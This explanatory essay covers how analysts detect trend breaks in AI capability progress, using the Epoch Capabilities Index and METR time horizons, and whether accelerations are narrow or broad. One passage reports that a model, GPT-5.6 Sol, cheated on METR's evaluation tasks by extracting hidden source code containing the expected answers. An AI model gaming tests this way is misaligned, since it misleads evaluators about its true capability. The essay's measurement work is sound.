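# Detecting trend breaks in AI capability progress: a few models or many?

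## What a trend break is and why its breadth matters

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend. In studies of AI progress, the trend is usually the rise of model scores over time, and researchers look for breaks because a steeper slope would be an early sign that progress had sped up. Scores have risen fairly steadily for years, which makes a change easier to notice. Even so, it can take months of new releases to distinguish a faster pace from one model's lucky result. Anyone who reports a break then has to say whether progress sped up for most AI developers or for only one.

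### Scores, records and lines

The data for detecting trend breaks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over long periods because it can't show differences in ability among models that all score 0% or among models that all score 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that models improve so fast that they spend little time between these extremes.

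Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number estimated from its scores on all of them. The main public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page presents as a single scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By November 2026 the highest score was 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it said that such a long series might reveal changes in the pace of progress, among other things.

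Most analyses of the pace of AI progress leave out most models and keep only the record models, meaning those that scored strictly higher than every earlier model when they came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) labels these models "SOTA (state of the art) on release". Together they form the frontier. This rule can exclude even strong models. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.33 in October 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 in November, so it is excluded. Gemini 3 Pro set a new record of 153.99 five days later. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after that and scored 149.93, so it is also excluded, although it was Anthropic's best model at the time.

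An analyst then plots each remaining score against its release date and fits a straight line, score = *a* + *b*·*t*, where *t* is time in years and *b* is the slope in points per year. That line is the trend. If it changes at some date *T*, the breakpoint, the single line becomes two:

- before *T*: score = *a* + *b*₁·*t*
- from *T* on: score = *a* + *b*₁·*T* + *L* + *b*₂·(*t* − *T*)

Here *L* is the level shift, a one-time jump. If *b*₂ equals *b*₁, the old slope resumes after the jump, so progress is further along but no faster than before. If *b*₂ differs from *b*₁, there is a slope change, measured by the slope ratio, *b*₂ divided by *b*₁. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, computes this ratio when looking for accelerations. A jump and a slope change can also occur together, as they seem to have done in the 2024 speed-up.

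The sharp corner at *T* is a modeling convenience. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual, in which case the breakpoint is only the date at which two straight lines best approximate a curve.

### Fifteen points a year, then thirty

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, about the pace Epoch AI has measured for the frontier since April 2024, and then the pace doubles to 30, a slope ratio of 2. Anyone who could see the true trend line would call the change dramatic.

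Three months after the break, the old trend of 15 points a year would have added 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points, while the new trend has added 7.5. The 3.75-point gap is the only evidence of a break so far.

This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.54 to 158.38, almost seven points, and its interval for GPT-5.2 is eight points wide. Records also rise unevenly. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by a third of a point, and then Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 3.66 points, nearly the whole gap in the example. Only three models in that table set a record from August to December 2025, so an analyst estimating a new slope three months after a break may have only two data points.

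A level shift of 3.75 points with no change in slope would put the index at the same value after three months, which is a bigger problem than the size of the gap.

| Time since the breakpoint | Points gained if nothing changes | Points gained after a jump of 3.75, old slope | Points gained if the slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 12 months | 15 | 18.75 | 30 |

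We can tell the last two columns apart only by waiting for later results. This ambiguity has come up in a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that scored far above the earlier trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who had only the public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are plotted too.

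### Why forecasters watch for a break

Much of the interest in trend breaks comes from takeoff, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability. In the usual account, AI systems take over part of the work of building AI, which speeds up that work and produces systems that are better at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that some economic models predict such automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. If something like this began, a capability index should bend upwards. Ho and colleagues built their detector with this scenario in mind.

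In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from better methods. If computing power and methods each contributed half of the earlier growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

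Better methods depend on computing power as well as researchers' labour, because ideas have to be tested in experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in methods takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. The weights are guesses, as Cotra says.

If AI tools only doubled every researcher's effective labour, the same model, with the half-and-half split above, implies that methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and the index would climb roughly 18 points a year instead of 15. After three months, the difference would be less than one point. An apparently unchanged trend is therefore weak evidence that AI is not yet speeding up research. A visible doubling of the index's pace would point to a very large change inside the laboratories.

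People outside the frontier companies have little besides public benchmark scores for judging the pace of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that outsiders can hardly get a strong sense of the rate of research because most of it happens inside those companies. METR had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should be legally required to report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Public benchmark scores are imperfect, but anyone can check them and refit the trend line. They may become less useful, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)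 warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### A few models or most of them

An acceleration is narrow if progress speeds up in a small share of models, such as one developer's, and broad if it speeds up in most or all of them. There is no agreed cut-off between the two. Ho and colleagues use simulations to compare a world where 25% of models accelerate with one where all do.

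The frontier line alone cannot show whether a trend break comes from a few models or many, because it includes only record-setting models. One developer with a run of records could double the line's slope while every other developer kept improving at the old pace.

The two patterns call for different explanations. If only one developer's models have started improving faster, that developer may have a method the others lack. The cause may also be one unusually large model, which would be closer to a level shift, since the developer cannot repeat the same leap in size every few months. Or the apparent speed-up may be a measurement error. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing power the model uses while answering, and a change in any of these for one family of models can look like progress.

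A broad acceleration makes most of those accounts unlikely. It suggests that a method has spread through the industry, or that developers share a common cause, such as better chips or AI tools for research. It does not rule out a measurement fault, because all the scores would also rise together if every developer trained harder for the same kind of test.

Narrow accelerations can be serious too. If AI begins to automate AI research, the company with the strongest internal models may well speed up first, and for a while the data would show one developer pulling away.

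The estimated size of a trend break can depend on which developers' models are in the sample. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When the sample included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That pooled estimate includes Anthropic's models, so it does not show the change for the other developers alone.

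The obvious explanation is that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny reports two other possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the narrow acceleration would be a measurement error.

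The frontier trend can also bend upward when no individual company has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies it tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

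Capability records can also show a trend break when no developer has changed pace. Suppose one developer's best score is 150 points and rises by 15 a year, while a second developer's is 140 and rises by 25 a year. After a year, both are at 165. From then on, the second developer sets all the records, so the frontier's slope increases from 15 to 25 points a year, a ratio of 1.67.

### Breadth across skills

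People also use "broad" to describe an acceleration that covers many kinds of task, rather than many models. If every developer adopted the same training method for mathematics and code, nearly all models would improve faster, but only in those two skills. A single giant model that improved at everything would show an acceleration across many skills but in only one model.

The measures that sped up in 2024 lean towards the former. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have focused their training. The fourth, WeirdML V2, an index based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

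METR attached a similar caution to its work on Anthropic. According to Chan and Huamani's news report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for messier work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further. It uses data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google to argue that ability on real research tasks is well below what benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. This matters a great deal for takeoff because research consists of many kinds of work, and faster gains on the easier kinds do little to speed up a project held up by the harder ones. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models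 to users.

Each kind of breadth can also distort measurements of the other. An index compresses all skills into one number, but developers differ in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding many new coding tests to an index will therefore make a developer that specialises in code seem to speed up relative to the others.

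### The order of the work

Detection proceeds in steps, and a mistake in an early step carries into all the later ones.

1. Build a scale on which models from different years are comparable.
2. Choose the models that the trend should describe, whether record models only or a wider set.
3. Test whether a line with a break fits their scores better than a line without one, and estimate the breakpoint and the slope ratio.
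4. Check the breadth of the break, by refitting without the leading developer and by looking at separate skills.
5. Ask what caused it.

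## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

### Why a single benchmark hides a break

Benchmark scores stay between 0% and 100%, so when capability improves steadily, scores follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. This curve is usually modeled with the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which equals 50% at *x* = 0 and approaches 0% as *x* decreases and 100% as *x* increases.

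The table uses an invented benchmark on which a model of capability *C* scores σ(4 × (*C* − 2.2)). The 2.2 is the benchmark's difficulty, and the 4 sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose the best model's capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the frontier. The last two columns show the scores if that pace doubles after year 2 or after year 3.

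| Year | Capability, steady pace | Score, steady pace | Score if the pace doubles after year 2 | Score if the pace doubles after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 90.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 3.30 | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

At the steady pace, the score rises by 9 points in the first year, 40 in each of the next two and 9 in the fourth. Anyone who drew straight lines through these scores would conclude that progress sped up more than fourfold after year 1 and slowed just as sharply after year 3, though the pace never changed. The real doublings barely show in the scores. If the pace doubles after year 3, the final score is 99.9% instead of 98.8%.

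In principle an analyst can undo the curve by converting each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which rise by 2.2 every year in the steady column. But this magnifies small errors near the ceiling. If the invented benchmark has 100 questions, going from 50 right to 51 raises the estimated capability by 0.01 units, about a week of progress at the frontier's pace. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.18 units, almost four months of progress. A couple of questions with faulty answer keys would hide any trend break there. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem near the bottom of the scale, since guessing among four options earns 25%.

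On the invented benchmark, the best model's score rises from 10% to 90% in two years. Epoch AI reports that real benchmarks similarly tend to saturate within one to three years. Tracking a trend for several years on each side of a possible break therefore requires many benchmarks of increasing difficulty and a way to put them on one scale.

### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to every model and benchmark at once:

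score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

*C*_m is the capability of model *m*. *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep.

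Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can estimate model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes from the scores alone. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 4. Model A scores 90% on an easy one and 20% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium one and 10% on a hard one. The scores on the medium benchmark put B's capability 0.69 units above A's. A's 90% puts the easy benchmark's difficulty 0.55 units below A's capability, and B's 10% puts the hard benchmark's difficulty 0.55 units above B's capability. We can then predict the two missing scores, 0.7% for A on the hard benchmark and 99.3% for B on the easy one. With more models per benchmark, the data can determine the slopes too.

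The fit uses ordinary least squares. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues add L² regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, with a strength of 0.1. Without some penalty, the program could assign an absurdly high difficulty to a benchmark on which every model scores nearly zero, because doing so would barely worsen the fit. The calculation takes a few seconds.

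Two ambiguities remain, which statisticians call identifiability problems:

- Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences *C*_m − *D*_b unchanged, so the predicted scores do not change either.
- Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the products unchanged, again with the same predictions.

The data therefore cannot fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. This convention is harmless for trend breaks. Shifting the zero point does not change the trend's slope, and changing the unit multiplies the slopes before and after a breakpoint by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

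The data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, which combines its own tests with outside sources. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit estimates 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two fixed by convention), so there are about five scores for each. The fitted curves account for roughly 86% of the variation in the scores.

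### From capability units to the ECI

On this raw scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one raw unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The frontier's growth of 0.55 raw units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year. This is a little below the 15 points a year measured since April 2024 because it also includes the slower period before then.

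Epoch AI keeps adding data to its index, which drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own results have not changed, because each update refits all models together. This matters most for the newest models, whose hardest benchmarks have few good results to calibrate them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, since most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. An apparent break in the last few months of the series can therefore shrink or grow when new scores arrive.

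### Single questions and human hours

The method closely resembles item response theory, a framework from psychology and education. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed it to separate a person's true ability from the difficulty of the test. Item response theory gives each question its own difficulty and uses data on whether each test-taker answered it correctly. Ho and colleagues instead use one average score per benchmark, because many developers publish nothing more detailed.

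Using one score per benchmark lets the analysis cover far more benchmarks over a far longer period, but it makes the weighting arbitrary. MMLU, a test with about 16,000 questions, enters as a single number. If someone split it into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. With question-level data, the split would make no difference.

METR's time horizon uses almost the same equation with a different ruler. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a length *t*, the time a skilled human needs for it. As METR (2026) sets out in a March post on its modelling assumptions, the chance that a model succeeds is

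*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so log *h* replaces capability and log *t* replaces difficulty. The slope β now belongs to the model rather than the benchmark, and it strongly affects the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the 80% horizon is little more than one hour.

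The main difference is that the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly models do on it, while METR's suite measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Time is a unit anyone can understand, but it is easy to read too much into it here. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

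To connect the two measures, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, and kept the rest for validation. The result, in minutes, was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, managed 0.75 on its own, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For GPT-5 the formula gives about three hours, against the two hours and 17 minutes that METR cites. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points, close to the five points that Epoch AI gives as a rule of thumb.

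The R² of 0.85 between the ECI and the time horizon is high partly because newer models score higher on almost any test. Two measures with nothing else in common would still correlate across several years of releases. The correlation is evidence that the two measures put models in roughly the same order, with roughly matching gaps, but it is much weaker evidence that their trends would change slope in the same month.

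### Does the choice of benchmarks matter?

Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks. The frontier's slope had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The direction and rough pace of progress therefore depend little on which benchmarks are included. But the top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom, so one analyst could estimate a pace about 50% faster than another's just by using different benchmarks, even if neither made an error and the trend had no break.

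A slope ratio should be steadier than a slope, because anything that stretches the whole scale cancels out. A set of benchmarks that inflates the scores of recent models more than those of old ones would still distort the ratio. The random removals do not test for this, since they produce only a single slope for the whole period.

Developers might also train for the tests they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks, nine that at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported and ten that none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similarly hard. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. They then randomly shuffled benchmarks between the groups to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

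There are good reasons to be cautious about that result. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. A difference of 0.12 units is also about three ECI points, nearly as much as the 3.75 points that doubling the pace of progress would add over three months. And a developer can train for a test without reporting its score. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

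### A scale near its ceiling

Combining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. On each benchmark, a small gain in capability raises a model's score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. On the invented benchmark from the start of this section, the same small gain raises the score of a model at 98.8% about one twenty-first as much as that of a model at 50%. If the newest models score above 95% on most of the tests in an index, a handful of hard tests determine nearly all of the differences among them, and these are the models analysts check for a break.

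By February 2026, METR (2026) described its time horizon suite, Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated in a progress report. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR (2026) disclosed when it released the suite in January that it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its fit, which had penalised steep success curves and so made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which lengthened the model's horizon. For a weak model the penalty did the opposite. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is at most five or six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. For detecting breaks, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because it raised the newest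 points and lowered the oldest, making the trend steeper than it should have been.

The same post shows how little the data constrained the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, including some the model had failed, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The extra passes lowered the estimate because they allowed a steeper fitted curve. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions cut the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of five optimisation tasks. METR notes that such variations generally stay inside its confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

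In June the method broke down for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR graded those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
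| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three values is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. That is a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months, or about 23 ECI points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR considers none of the values robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is sensible for assessing risk, but a judgment based partly on the trend cannot be evidence about whether the trend has held.

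Until an update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new task suite on 20 November 2026, METR's tracker carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the measurement ceiling has risen, though the lengths of the longest tasks are still based on estimated human times.

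The new suite also tests judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A time horizon for tasks of that kind would be very different, so the measured horizon depends more and more on which tasks METR includes.

### Capability has no natural unit

Even if all these measurements were perfect, the word "acceleration" would still be a problem because it compares distances on the scale. If a model's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next, progress was twice as fast in the second year only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much capability as a point near the bottom. Nobody has a way to check this for capability, though we can for length or time.

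Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but notes that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity. On that curve, a rise from 1.2% to 10% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 10% to 50%. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the first rise counts for less than a quarter as much as the second. Both versions fitted the scores about equally well, so the scores do not single out one correct spacing. In practice, overlapping benchmarks should make the choice matter less, since most models are in the middle range of some test, where the two curves nearly agree.

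The choice between the ECI and the time horizon matters far more. The logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with capability, so steady growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours and the ECI rises 15 points a year, with every five points doubling the horizon. The horizon was 1.5 hours a year ago and will be 96 hours a year from now. Measured in hours, the second year's gain is eight times the first, even though the ECI shows no break. If the ECI's pace instead doubles now to 30 points a year, the horizon will reach 768 hours in a year, and the second year's gain in hours will be 72 times the first.

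Hours are an odd unit for capability, because each doubling would count for more than all earlier progress combined, but they are a reasonable unit for the amount of work a model can take over. Neither axis is wrong, so anyone who reports an acceleration has to say which one they used.

Some claims do not depend on the axis. Any rescaling that keeps the models in order leaves these results alone:

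| Claim | After a change of scale |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another, or set a record | Unchanged |
| One developer trails another by six months | Unchanged |
| One developer took half as long as another to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's | Unchanged |
| The trend has a sharp corner in a certain month | Unchanged if the new scale is smooth at that point |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | Can change |
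| Progress since a certain date has been twice as fast as before | Can become almost any ratio |

A smooth change of scale preserves a sharp corner in the trend, and even the ratio of the slopes just before and just after it, because it multiplies both slopes by the same number. In the example above, the horizon grows by about 25 hours a year just before the break and 50 just after it, the same ratio of 2 as in the ECI. But record models arrive months apart, so analysts can't measure the slope at an instant. They have to average over long stretches, and the curvature of the scale then affects the ratio. A gradual acceleration has no corner, so a suitable change of scale can straighten it completely.

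Most headline claims are vulnerable to distortions in the scale. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, as thezvi relays it, is a ratio of ECI slopes. Comparisons between developers are more reliable if they cover the same part of the scale, because any distortion there affects both developers equally.

Trend breaks still have meaning despite this objection. If progress follows a straight line on a fixed scale for years and then departs from it, something has changed, whether or not the scale's unit is natural. The models may have changed, or the scale may have, if the departure comes where new benchmarks replace old ones.

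Defenders of the 2024 speed-up reply that several measures agree. Ho and colleagues found a slope ratio of 1.95 in their capability scores, and METR found that the horizon's doubling time had shortened from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels. This agreement makes a bug in one group's code or a few bad tasks an unlikely explanation.

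Agreement between the two measures does much less to rule out an artefact that they share. Both use logistic curves, and both join easier tests to harder, later ones. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list with release dates, 22 came out in or after April 2024, the month where their fit puts the breakpoint. Suppose the newer benchmarks have a true slope of 5 but the fit gives them 4, which a penalty on large values could cause. Every capability gap measured on them would come out 25% too wide, so steady progress would appear to become 1.25 times as fast at about the point where those benchmarks take over. METR's suite has a similar join between its short software tasks and its longer ones.

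The coincidence of dates is not proof by itself, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also appeared in 2024 and may well have caused both the faster progress and the demand for harder tests. An error of this size would also explain only part of a ratio near 2.

Naam points out that benchmarks also share a bias toward clean tasks, because a program must be able to check the answers. Every index built from them inherits this bias. METR itself has found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. Adding more automatically graded benchmarks would not expose the bias. Records of how models perform on real work might, but they go back only months, so they can't show whether the trend broke in 2024.

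## Choosing the models a trend is fitted to

AI progress can appear to speed up or slow down depending on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the ECI frontier lists scores for more than 200 models released since 2023. The table below groups the models that came out in the first half of each year.

| First half of | Models | Median score | Gain on the year before | Best score | Gain on the year before |
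|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 98.2 | – | 126.2 | – |
| 2024 | 31 | 119.8 | 21.6 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 33 | 139.6 | 19.8 | 147.5 | 17.5 |
| 2026 | 41 | 149.4 | 9.7 | 162.5 | 15.0 |

The trend in the best score sped up over the three years, while the trend for all models slowed down. The best score barely moved in the first year, then gained 15 points or more in each of the next two. The median gained about 20 points in each of the first two years and half as much in the third.

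Much of the median's early climb probably comes from a change in the sample. Most of the 2023 models are small open ones such as LLaMA-7B, which scores 96, while the 2026 list is mostly commercial developers' current products. Epoch AI staff have also said they prioritise testing frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

A trend through all models mixes progress with changes in who releases what and which releases get tested. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, it also released a mini version that scores 145.9 and a nano version that scores 141.1. The gap of nearly nine points between the largest and smallest versions equals more than seven months of frontier progress. If developers released more small models alongside their large ones, the average score would fall even though no developer had lost any capability.

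### What the narrower selections leave out

Record models avoid this problem, but there are very few of them. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, compared with 180 that now beat GPT-4's original level. OpenAI also made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026, while Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic one. For most of that period, Anthropic could have doubled its pace or stalled without changing the record trend, as long as it stayed behind the leader.

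An analyst can fit a line to one company's models alone, and comparing these lines across companies helps show how broad an acceleration is. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, nine Anthropic models set a new best score for the company. A straight line through their scores rises 15.5 points a year, compared with 14.6 for the overall records of the same period, but this difference is too small to mean much with only nine data points.

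Even within one company, the estimated trend depends heavily on the analyst's choices. METR's main analysis put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, but Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Another option is to use main numbered releases, which Epoch AI defines as the numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. This includes strong models that narrowly missed a record, such as GPT-5.1, and lets the series fall as well as rise. But companies choose their version numbers partly for marketing, and the rule leaves out every other developer, including xAI, whose Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3's score in July 2025.

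Epoch AI also separates reasoning models from the rest and fits a line to the records of each group. The slope is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, a ratio of a little over 2. When Epoch AI fitted the best scores of all models with a breakpoint in April 2024, the pace rose by 90%, a ratio of 1.9. Both methods show that progress sped up, but the first includes models that never held the overall record. For example, GPT-4.5 counts as a record among non-reasoning models with a score of 137.6, five points below what OpenAI's o1 reached two months earlier.

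### Filling in the days between records

Two other options turn the records into a daily series. The first uses the best score available on each day, so the series stays flat between records and jumps at each new one. The second draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes each day's value from that line.

The first option makes the series sensitive to how often companies release models. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves by a steady 15 points a year and companies release it every six months. The best public score matches the internal one on release day and is 7.5 points behind just before the next release, so it is 3.75 points behind on average. With monthly releases, the average shortfall is about 0.6 points. Switching from half-yearly to monthly releases would therefore lift the daily series by about three points, even if internal progress stayed the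 same. Epoch AI uses interpolation to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

Interpolation between records cannot extend past the latest one, because the next record has not happened yet. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's table had beaten it by mid-August, when the fitted trend had reached 164.5. The daily best score stays flat over this period and ends two points below the trend. The interpolated series and the list of record models both stop in June, so neither shows this period.

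Both daily series also overstate the amount of data. A daily series turns the 18 overall records in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5, into nearly 1,200 values. A standard regression that treated each day as a separate observation would understate the slope's uncertainty by a factor of about eight.

Epoch AI prepared the data for its April 2026 comparison of trend curves in four ways (records, main releases, daily best and interpolated) and reached the same high-level conclusions with each. This is reassuring for a change as large as the one in 2024, but less so for a small or recent change, where adding or removing three points could alter the conclusion.

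### More releases, higher records

Records can also rise faster just because companies release more models. Suppose scores scatter independently around the trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 10 releases would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the trend, or about 6.2 points, and the best of 20 would be 1.87 standard deviations above it, or about 7.5 points.

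If the number of releases doubles from 10 to 20 a year, the best score of the year rises by an extra 1.3 points, even though the typical model is no better than the old trend predicts. That is about a month of progress at 15 points a year, and about a third of the extra gain from a real doubling of the pace over three months.

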